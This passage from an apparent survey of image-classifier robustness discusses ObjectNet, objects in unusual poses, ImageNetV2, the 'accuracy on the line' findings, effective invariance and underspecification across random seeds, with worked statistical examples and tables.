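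As the first group grew, accuracy on the second group rose considerably for blur and similar filters, but by only a few percent for rotations of 90 or 180 degrees. When the first group was very small, the network identified its members' transformed pictures almost perfectly because it had learned to treat the transformation itself as a sign of those people. It therefore often mislabeled transformed pictures of everyone else as members of the first group.

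The rotation result comes from one older network, AlexNet, and only from faces. Zaidi and colleagues did not test rotation on ImageNet because its objects already appear at various angles. Still, an experimenter who augments only some classes cannot assume that the others will benefit.

Some nuisance variation is also hard to add by computer. A program can tilt a photograph of a chair, but the photograph does not show the chair's underside, so someone has to turn the chair over and take another picture.

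### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, describe a test set made in this way. They paid people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to photograph household objects at home. For each picture:

1. The worker chose an object they owned from a short list of names. With two exceptions, they saw no example of it, so that they wouldn't look for a standard-looking one.
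2. The worker's phone showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required pose.
3. The worker took the object to a given room, posed it, and lined it up with the box on the camera screen.

The program drew the conditions at random from 50 rotations, four kinds of room and three camera angles (from above, from the side and at 45 degrees). Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs, covering 313 classes. They threw out many of the others because the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object.

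ObjectNet spreads its photographs across the values of each factor, but it can't cover every combination within a class, because the three factors make 600 combinations and each class has only about 160 photographs.

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's pictures of those classes than on ImageNet's. In a pilot study, seven people correctly identified the objects in ObjectNet's pictures about 95% of the time.

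#### Whether pose and background caused the drop

A new test set differs from the old one in many ways, including the cameras and the lighting. Barbu and colleagues therefore broke down the accuracy of one network, ResNet-152, by condition. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. Keeping only the favourable settings mostly restored its ImageNet accuracy. In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews, one reviewer took this to rule out lighting or some other variable as the main cause of the drop in accuracy.

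The breakdown is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers ranked the settings separately for each class, using the same images on which they measured accuracy. Even if the room made no difference, one of the four rooms would come out best by luck. With about 41 images per class and room and an overall accuracy of 29%, chance alone could put the best room up to about 15 points ahead of the worst on average, which is the whole reported gap. For the three viewpoints, chance could account for up to about 10 of the 15 points. Rotation, background and viewpoint may well cause much of the drop, but this calculation can't show how much.

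Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet images per class raised accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 39%. Sixteen images per class raised it to 45%, and 64, which took half the dataset, raised it only to 50%. This is some further evidence that the unfamiliar look of the photographs was not the only problem, since a few examples should have been enough to fix that. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so the test mainly shows that their features were not good enough for these pictures.

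#### The objection about cropping

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the networks had been given the wrong task. ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up, whereas many ObjectNet pictures show a room with several objects in it. A network that labels the table instead of the banana on it may still be able to recognise the banana.

Borji drew a box around the correct object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points over Borji's own results on whole pictures, and by 10 to 15 points over the higher whole-picture figures that Barbu and colleagues had reported. Accuracy on bananas, for example, rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

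The objection explains part of the drop, but Borji also concluded that a large gap remains. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), an earlier version of the analysis, estimated that gap at 15 points or more, even on generous assumptions. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports similar results for larger networks. Their accuracy improved with the boxes, but the overall trend between networks stayed the same.

Cropping also makes the object large and centred again, as it usually is in ImageNet photos. Size, position and clutter are nuisance factors too, so the accuracy regained by cropping partly measures how much the networks depend on the usual framing. The cropped score is relevant for a program that receives pictures with the boxes already drawn, but the uncropped score is fairer for one that has to label any photo sent from a phone.

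Some of the remaining errors come from ObjectNet itself. Borji found wrong labels in it, as well as objects that people could hardly recognise, such as a tennis racket seen from an extreme angle.

#### Scores of newer models

The best models of 2025 do far better. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports results for networks trained on billions of captioned web images, which classify a picture by matching it to written labels. The largest scored 88.2% on the shared ObjectNet classes and 85.4% on ImageNet, while the smallest scored 71.9% and 78.4%. The ImageNet figure covers all 1,000 classes, including some very similar breeds of dog, so the largest model's higher ObjectNet score does not mean that unusual poses have become easier to classify than usual ones.

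The large drop of 2019 is therefore no longer typical of the strongest networks. But results in *DINOv3* (2025) show that test accuracy can still hide big differences. The ImageNet column here uses corrected labels.

| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 87.3% | 47.8% |
| Perception Encoder, base | 87.5% | 57.9% |
| DINOv2, large | 89.7% | 64.7% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 90.1% | 74.9% |
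| DINOv3, huge | 90.3% | 78.6% |

The first two networks differ by 0.2 points on ImageNet and by 10 on ObjectNet. From the top row to the bottom, ImageNet accuracy rises by 3 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 31. The two papers tested the networks differently, so their scores are not comparable. The large Perception Encoder, for instance, reached 84.7% on ObjectNet in its own paper.

Researchers still use ObjectNet as a robustness test, for example in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), but there seem to be no published scores for the leading vision-language models of late 2026.

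### Objects in unusual poses

Computer graphics can isolate the effect of pose, because a program can rotate an object without changing anything else. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) used 3D models of 17 objects, including a jeep, a park bench and a forklift. They made 27,540 pictures with the object rotated between 11 and 349 degrees about one of three axes, and compared the results on these with the results on pictures in which the object was within 10 degrees of upright.

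All 38 networks did worse on the unusual poses. The drop ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points and averaged 29.5. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million pictures, lost the least, although a version of SWAG trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures had the highest ImageNet accuracy.

Augmentation may explain the order. Noisy Student's training included rotated and slanted copies of the images, while SWAG's included only crops and mirror images. Noisy Student was very robust when the whole picture was rotated, as it had been in training. It was less robust when only the object was rotated against an upright background, and least robust when the object was turned in depth to show another side.

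Abbas and Deny found that, for most networks, accuracy under combined rotation and scaling was close to the product of the accuracies under each alone. A network that gets 80% right under rotation and 70% under scaling would then get about 56% right under both. If six factors each left an accuracy of 95% and combined in the same way, accuracy under all six would be about 74%. The many combinations missing from a test set are therefore more worrying than the score for any single factor would suggest.

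#### Comparisons with people

Some poses make an object hard for anyone to recognise. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) therefore gave people and networks the same 147 background-free pictures of 51 kinds of object. Each picture came with two labels to choose from, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Upright | Unusual pose |
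|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The vision networks were at least as good as people on upright objects. On unusual poses, they scored 32 points lower than people with unlimited time, who took two seconds on average. A test set of only upright pictures would not have shown this difference.

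Ollikka and colleagues selected pictures in a way that makes the gap between people and networks look larger than it is. They chose nearly half of the unusual poses because EfficientNet had failed on them, and networks tend to fail on the same pictures. On the poses that EfficientNet had got right, the five networks averaged 80.0%, while people were still close to 100%. The gap remains on those poses, but it is nearer 20 points than 30.

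People needed time to do this well. When they saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern, they did about as well as the networks but made mistakes on different pictures. The networks classified a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because of the shape of its legs, but most people recognized the stretcher even then. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people use an object's overall structure, while networks rely on details. They also suggest that the brain's feedback connections need extra time, whereas the networks use the same amount of computation on every picture.

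Among the vision-language models, all from 2024 or earlier, upright accuracy was again a poor predictor of accuracy on unusual poses. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash both had perfect scores on upright objects but were 13 points apart on turned ones. Gemini's accuracy on the turned objects was within sampling error of human accuracy, so a machine can have this kind of robustness. Like the people with unlimited time, these models received the two labels along with the picture and could compare how well each fitted. That may have helped, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did poorly on the unusual poses.

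#### Vision-language models in 2026

All of those models now have much stronger successors, but nobody appears to have published the same test for them. The nearest recent results are for other tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports scores on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as folding, jigsaws and three-dimensional views, each with an ordinary version and a distribution-shifted one. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the ordinary version and 80.6% on the shifted one. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. The models had no special training on either version, so the shifted puzzles may simply be harder.

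*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) changes an object's context instead of its pose. Models systematically struggled to name objects in unusual settings, and most identified an object's colour correctly only about 30% of the time. The pictures are deliberately unusual, so ordinary users would see few like them. But the results suggest that the models of 2026 still rely on which things usually appear together, as the ImageNet networks relied on typical framing.

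### How much weight rare conditions deserve

One could reply that test sets should give rare conditions little weight. If one photograph in a thousand shows an upside-down chair, failing on upside-down chairs adds only one error per thousand photographs, and on this view the classifier's makers should work on more common errors.

Some evidence for this view comes from another test by Abbas and Deny, which used about 10,000 images from videos that people made while walking around real objects. The networks' accuracy on these images was, on average, only 5.2 points lower than on a newer ImageNet-style test set, and four networks trained on very large collections did nearly as well on both. People who walk around a bench rarely film it from below, so the videos contained few of the difficult poses.

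Making a classifier robust to rare conditions can also lower its accuracy on ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues found that random augmentation lowered their ImageNet network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by ten points. Azulay and Weiss warn that guaranteed invariance for every possible image may lower accuracy on data with a strong photographers' bias. The usual position of an object is useful information, which an invariant classifier ignores.

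But the argument assumes that conditions occur as often in use as in the test data. A robot picking objects out of a bin encounters them at every angle, and a ceiling camera records them all from above. In the formula, $p_{\text{use}}$ is then far from $p_{\text{test}}$, and error rates that hardly counted in the test dominate the result. The frequencies can also change over time. Barbu and colleagues point out that an adversary can exploit a dataset's biases, which may make the worst condition the most frequent one.

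The argument also depends on every error being equally harmful, wherever it happens. Suppose the uneven classifier from the table processes 100,000 images in which each condition occurs exactly as often as in the test data. It makes about 900 errors in usual conditions and 100 in rare ones. If an error in the rare conditions is ten times as harmful, because the object is, say, an overturned lorry on a motorway, those 100 errors account for more than half of the total harm.

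Even when the test set matches the frequencies seen in use and every error is equally serious, the errors on one transformation may all fall on the same person. If a company sells 1,000 cameras and one customer has to mount theirs sideways, sideways pictures make up 0.1% of the total. If the uneven classifier always fails on sideways pictures, it would still be 99% accurate over all the cameras, but that customer would never get a correct label.

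## When test accuracy does predict robustness

Researchers who have tested hundreds of networks on new kinds of images have mostly found that the networks with the best ordinary test accuracy also did best on the new images. A classifier can still have 99% test accuracy and fail on every sideways picture, but such cases don't show that test accuracy is usually a poor guide to robustness.

### A second test set for ImageNet

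Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the steps that had produced the original ones. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, uploaded at about the same time, and had workers on Mechanical Turk pick out those that showed the right object. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. These are some of the results:

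| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Every classifier did worse on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

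$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

A gain of one point on the original images therefore went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones.

Chance cannot explain drops of 11 to 14 points, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most one point. The newest networks also gained more accuracy on the new images than on the old ones. They should have gained less if years of choosing designs by their scores on the original test images had produced designs that suited those images in particular.

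Recht and colleagues think that the new images are slightly harder. They also made two easier versions of the set from photographs that more of the workers had selected. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main version than on the original test set, but 2.1 points higher on the version with the most widely selected photographs. It is unclear why the harder images are hard, but Recht and colleagues list small objects and unusual poses among the possible reasons. If that is right, geometric variation accounts for part of the drop even in a careful copy of the original test set.

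### Why the results might fall on a line

The fit is even better on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches out differences near 100%, where one percentage point may be a large share of the remaining errors.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce a straight line on this scale. Suppose that every image has a difficulty $\tau$, every network has a skill $s$, and the probability of a correct label is $\Phi(s - \tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the network's accuracy on it is

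$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

For two test sets, one can solve the first equation for $s$ and put the result into the second:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_2) = \frac{\sqrt{1+\sigma_1^2}}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_2^2}}\;\Phi^{-1}(a_1) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_2^2}}.$$

The relation between the two accuracies doesn't depend on a network's skill, so all networks lie on the same line. For example, if $\sigma = 1$ for both sets and the second is harder by 0.5, a network with 84% accuracy on the first set scores 74% on the second, and one with 50% scores 36%. The better network loses 10 points and the worse one loses 14, similar to the drops on ImageNetV2.

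The model assumes that images have the same order of difficulty for every network. This is plausible for networks trained on the same photographs in similar ways, but training a network on rotated digits changes the order. Tilted digits become almost as easy as upright ones for that network but stay hard for the others, so a single number can no longer describe each network's skill.

### Accuracy on the line

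In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on images like its training data against its accuracy on images from a different source, both on the probit scale. The $R^2$ in the table is the share of the variation among models that a straight line explains.

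| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected images (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
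| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues also varied model size, regularisation, training length and the number of training images one at a time. Each change moved the models along the line relating test accuracy to accuracy on CIFAR-10.2. They found the same on four other shifts, including fog and satellite images. A regulariser that improves test accuracy should therefore improve accuracy on the shifted images too.

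They prove a related result for a simple case with two classes. Each class is a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, and the classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. The shift rescales the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and moves the centres a distance $\beta$ in a random direction. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(a_2) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_1)\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

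A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. With that many dimensions, $\beta/(\gamma\sigma) = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the classifier lies within 0.05 of the line, which is about 1.6 percentage points at an accuracy of 75%. It lies this close because a random direction in so many dimensions is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one direction the classifier uses.

The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. A search for the worst rotation violates this requirement because it chooses the shift based on the classifier's outputs. Training on rotated images also violates it because the training data then contain information about the shift. Miller and colleagues list both adversarial shifts and extra training data as exceptions. Both exceptions apply to the two MNIST networks that Engstrom and colleagues trained, which had the same test accuracy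 but scored 26% and 97% under the worst of 775 transformations.

#### Effective robustness

If accuracy on shifted images usually rises with ordinary accuracy, a high score on the shifted images may only mean that a network is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract the score that one would expect. They fit a curve $\beta$ to networks trained without any special method for robustness, and define the effective robustness of a network $f$ as

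$$\rho_{\text{eff}}(f) = a_2(f) - \beta\big(a_1(f)\big),$$

its distance above that curve. With the ImageNetV2 formula as the curve, a network with an original accuracy of 76% should score 64.2% on the new images. If it scores 68%, its effective robustness is 3.8 points.

An inaccurate network can also lie above the curve. A network with 60% original accuracy should score 46.4% on the shifted set, so a score of 50% gives it an effective robustness of 3.6 points, although the 76% network does much better on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is how much a training method changes a network's shifted accuracy. A useful method should improve both measures, but only a few of their 204 models had positive values of both, and none had large values of both.

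These studies tested natural shifts, meaning new photographs rather than altered copies of old ones. Miller and colleagues report that the ImageNet models also followed a linear trend on ObjectNet, where household objects appear in unusual poses. That is the closest these studies come to testing geometric robustness, but ObjectNet also changes backgrounds and viewpoints. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) adds that robustness to artificial changes does not necessarily carry over to natural ones, so the linear trend on new photographs may not hold for images rotated by a program.

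#### The dropout result and the line

Of these findings, the one about regularisation comes closest to contradicting the 2016 dropout result. The best and worst CIFAR-10 classifiers that Recht and colleagues list imply a slope of about 1 on the probit scale, which can be used to estimate how far the digit networks' results were from a linear trend. With the same slope, dropout's gain in accuracy would have raised the larger digit network's score from 0.83 to about 0.88 under medium transformations and from 0.36 to 0.44 under severe ones. The actual scores with dropout were 0.82 and 0.37.

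The shortfall is real but modest, and much smaller than it looked in the comparison with a proportional cut in errors. The estimate is also rough, because the 2016 score measures confidence and the slope for transformed digits is unknown. If the line were flat enough, the networks trained with dropout would still fall on it. Adding a layer gives stronger evidence that no single line fits, because it raised the robustness scores far more than dropout did, with a much smaller gain in accuracy.

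The two studies are therefore compatible. Miller and colleagues show that regularisation usually helps on new images when the shift resembles the ones they tested, while Fawzi and Frossard report a shift on which one regulariser barely helped.

### Invariance and accuracy across 150 networks

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, come closer to the subject by measuring rotation directly. They turned test images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and gave each network a score called effective invariance. If $p$ is the network's confidence in its label for the original image and $p_t$ its confidence in its label for the turned one, the score for the pair is

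$$\mathrm{EI} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{p\,p_t} & \text{if the two labels agree,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a network returns "7" with confidence 0.99 before a rotation and 0.81 afterward, its score is 0.90. If the predicted label changes, the score is 0, however confident the network is. Like consistency, the score doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct.

Deng and colleagues compared the invariance scores of 150 ImageNet models with their accuracy on the same images. The correlations were between 0.91 and 0.93 on the ordinary validation set and three shifted sets. Among 90 CIFAR-10 models, they were above 0.90. More accurate networks therefore tended to be more invariant, both on familiar kinds of images and under shifts of style and source.

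Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. A network that is 90% accurate on a set of images and 90% accurate on the same images after rotation must give at least 80% of them the same label both times, because its labels match whenever both are correct. If both accuracies are 60%, the minimum is only 20%. The score also increases with the network's confidence. Average confidence alone predicted accuracy on the shifted sets less well than the full score did. Label consistency alone was also a weaker predictor than the full score, but by a smaller margin.

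The correlation with accuracy depends strongly on how robustness is measured. When Deng and colleagues instead used a standard distance to compare the full lists of probabilities before and after the rotation, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.86 on the ordinary images but lay between −0.30 and +0.13 on the shifted sets. The accuracy a network lost under rotation, in percentage points, also correlated poorly with its accuracy on the shifted sets. Defining robustness as a small loss of accuracy would therefore lead to a different conclusion about the same 150 networks.

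Deng and colleagues compared networks that differ in design, size and training data. They did not test the effect of adding dropout to a single network, so their findings are consistent with the dropout result. They also expect networks with built-in rotation invariance to deviate from the trend. In a smaller comparison, 14 ResNet-50 networks trained with heavy data augmentation followed the trend on two test sets but not on a third, which contained photographs that an earlier network had misclassified. Three networks trained on more real images followed it on all three test sets.

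#### Errors on images that the data could contain

In 2019, Stutz, Hein and Schiele gave a more theoretical reason to expect accuracy and robustness to improve together. The data manifold is the set of images that a data source could plausibly produce. If someone might have written a slightly tilted 7, that image lies on the manifold, and a classifier that misreads it has made an ordinary generalisation error. A classifier that generalises better should then also be more robust to such changes. Stutz and colleagues contrast these errors with those on the usual adversarial examples, which lie off the manifold because their finely tuned pixel noise does not occur naturally.

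This is a good objection to treating every failure on a rotated image as separate from test error. But it concerns what counts as an error, and a test score also depends on how often each kind of image occurs, so failures on rare tilts hardly lower it. The severe transformations of 2016 also included shapes that hardly occur in MNIST, where every digit is centred and has a standard size. The argument does not predict that dropout should help with those shapes.

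### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions. In one, classifiers had to detect breast cancer in small images of tissue. Networks with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals that supplied their training data scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital, which stained and scanned its tissue differently. Large differences between models remained when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. Strong data augmentation reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

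Another exception is random noise added to CIFAR-10 images. With ordinary Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel independently, the $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as real pictures, in which neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. In the two-class theory, the reason is that independent noise adds variation in directions where natural pictures hardly vary, so ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of how much a classifier relies on them. In that setting, a penalty on the size of the weights does improve robustness beyond what the line predicts. A regulariser can therefore move a classifier off the line in either direction, depending on the shift.

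Pretraining also changed the line for the wildlife cameras but not for the satellite images. Miller and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on ImageNet have learned some invariance to viewpoint, which helps with cameras at unfamiliar angles. This would help little with satellite images, which all show the ground from above.

#### Inverse correlations

Networks with higher test accuracy sometimes do worse on the shifted data. Teney and colleagues (2023) reported this inverse correlation, along with other patterns, on some real datasets when they compared a more varied selection of models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how noise in the training data can cause the inverse correlation when the data also contain many nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label. The paper proves that this combination can force a linear classifier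 to have a large error under shift.

Another cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps predict the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. If most of the training photographs of bobcats were taken in daylight, a network may use daylight as evidence for a bobcat. This improves its test accuracy but causes errors at night.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures inside datasets where networks with higher ordinary accuracy also appeared to have higher accuracy on shifted images. They trained up to 4,200 networks per dataset and recorded which shifted images each one classified correctly. They then used a program to search for a subset of those images on which ordinary and shifted accuracy had the lowest possible correlation, and checked the result on networks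 that had not been used in the search.

| Shifted images | Correlation, all images | Correlation, selected subset | Size of subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera site | 0.89 | −0.77 | 1,000 (16%) |
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 0.86 | −0.60 | 55,000 (77%) |

The correlation can be negative for 77% of the X-rays and still strongly positive across all of them. Suppose one network is 2 points less accurate than another on that 77% and 20 points more accurate on the remaining 23%. Its overall accuracy is then about 3 points higher, even though it does worse on the group that contains most of the images.

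A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so it needs controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had correlations near zero. The negative correlation on the X-rays also held, with a different strength, when checked on networks from different design families than those used in the search. The effect is therefore not just a result of selection, though its extent varies. Among sketches of everyday objects, only about 6% of the images formed a subset with a negative correlation.

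For the wildlife photographs, the images left out of the subset tended to show centred bobcats in daylight, while the selected ones showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras. This resembles the effect of photographers' habits in ImageNet, where typical, centred objects are the easiest to classify. Salaudeen and colleagues first wrote that the positive correlation is "often an artifact" of aggregation, but changed this to "can be" in the published abstract. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because finding these subsets takes a deliberate search.

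*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that ordinary test accuracy predicts accuracy on many popular robustness datasets because those datasets contain no harmful change in spurious correlations. A test set of mostly upright digits has a similar flaw as a measure of robustness to rotation, because it contains few rotated digits.

Vision-language models, which match pictures to written labels, showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 even on the selected subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of robustness. The models had no special training on either group of images, so both groups may have been equally unfamiliar, or both may have been in the web-scale training data.

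### Networks that differ only in random seed

The studies above compare networks with different designs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere.

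The table gives mean accuracies for 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The standard deviation between copies is in brackets. The four altered versions of the ImageNet pictures are at the highest severity.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
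| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images, compared with half a point on the ordinary test set. Sampling error is too small to explain this spread, since the standard error for 50,000 images at an accuracy near 20% is only 0.2 points.

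Ordinary accuracy did not predict which copies would do well on the altered images. All the correlations were weak enough to be consistent with zero. This was partly unavoidable, because the copies hardly differed in ordinary accuracy and the small differences looked like luck. When networks have nearly the same test accuracy, it can't be used to predict which of them will be more robust.

The results on ObjectNet are less dramatic. The spread of 0.2 points for ResNet-50 is twice that on ordinary images but still tiny. D'Amour and colleagues found some correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on ObjectNet (0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT), though only the BiT figure is clearly above zero. The copies had similar accuracy on ObjectNet but made different mistakes. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 51% of its images, compared with 25% of the ImageNet images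 from the same classes.

The BiT copies were pretrained on 300 million images but still varied more than the ResNet-50 copies under changed contrast and on ObjectNet. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of 2026, and training one of them even ten times would be very expensive.

#### Retinas and skin

D'Amour and colleagues did the same with two medical classifiers. The first detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies and measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The test set had 3,712 images from camera types in the training data, and they also tested the copies on 287 images from a new camera type.

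The AUC varied more between copies on the unfamiliar camera type than on the familiar ones. Smaller samples also produce more variation, but in a test that allowed for this, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was 0.7%. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types: their stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well. Their calibration clearly differed on the fifth type, which a clinic could not have learned from the usual test on familiar cameras.

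The evidence is weaker for the second classifier, which identifies skin conditions. Its ten copies varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall, but chance could easily explain the variation for three of the four skin types with reported tests. For type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour, with 798 images, the probability of variation that large arising by chance was 3%. With four tests, though, at least one result that low would turn up by chance about 11% of the time.

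Neither experiment involved rotated or shifted images. They are still relevant to geometric robustness because they show that ordinary training can leave a network's behaviour on unfamiliar images to chance, and many test sets contain too few tilted or oddly placed objects to rule this out for rotations and shifts.

### How a strong correlation can coexist with no correlation

The lines that Miller and colleagues found are consistent with the scatter that D'Amour and colleagues found when you consider the range of accuracies. The nine invented networks below come from three generations of design, with three training runs per generation.

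| Generation | Run | Test accuracy | Accuracy under rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 59% | 32% |
| Old | 2 | 60% | 26% |
| Old | 3 | 61% | 32% |
| Middle | 1 | 74% | 48% |
| Middle | 2 | 75% | 54% |
| Middle | 3 | 76% | 48% |
| New | 1 | 89% | 72% |
| New | 2 | 90% | 66% |
| New | 3 | 91% | 72% |

The correlation between test accuracy and accuracy under rotation is 0.98 across all nine networks, but exactly zero within each generation. Someone choosing between an old and a new network can rely on test accuracy, but it doesn't help in choosing among the three new ones, whose accuracies under rotation differ by up to 6 points.

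Now suppose that a regulariser adds one point to every network's test accuracy and nothing to its accuracy under rotation. The correlation among the nine regularised networks is still 0.98, because adding the same number to every value doesn't change a correlation. It is also 0.98 across all 18 networks. Test accuracy can therefore correlate almost perfectly with accuracy under rotation even when a change in training improves only test accuracy, which is roughly the effect Fawzi and Frossard reported for dropout.

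The correlation arises because many differences between generations of networks improve both accuracies. Newer networks tend to be larger and to have more training data, and more data usually includes more viewpoints. Only an experiment on a particular change can show whether that change improves both. Miller and colleagues ran such experiments on regularisation and found that it helped on shifts like fog and newly collected photographs.

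Real models' accuracies scatter similarly around the fitted line. The $R^2$ for ImageNetV2 was 0.996. If the models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, a typical model still lies about 0.03 from the line, which is about one percentage point at an accuracy of 70%. Two networks whose test accuracies differ by a tenth of a point could therefore easily rank in the opposite order on ImageNetV2.

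### Predicting robustness from internal features

When test accuracy can't separate networks with nearly equal scores, another measurement might. Ideally, it wouldn't require labelled images of the new kind, which are often unavailable. One candidate is effective invariance. Deng and colleagues found that it also tracked a single network's accuracy across many types of image corruption, with correlations above 0.9, so a low score on unlabelled images could be a sign of low accuracy on them.

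Methods that estimate accuracy on unlabelled data may fail in the same cases as the linear trend. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and reports that they fail on groups of images defined by strong spurious correlations. When the images were grouped by object type instead, the average rank correlation for five of the methods was between 0.64 and 0.79.

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, look at the features inside the network. They saved versions of a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10. For each version and each class, they drew a graph that links every image to the images with the most similar features, and computed two properties of it:

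- Torsion, their name for a measure of how many different ways the links connect the whole class.
- Curvature, a measure of how much the neighbourhoods of linked images overlap.

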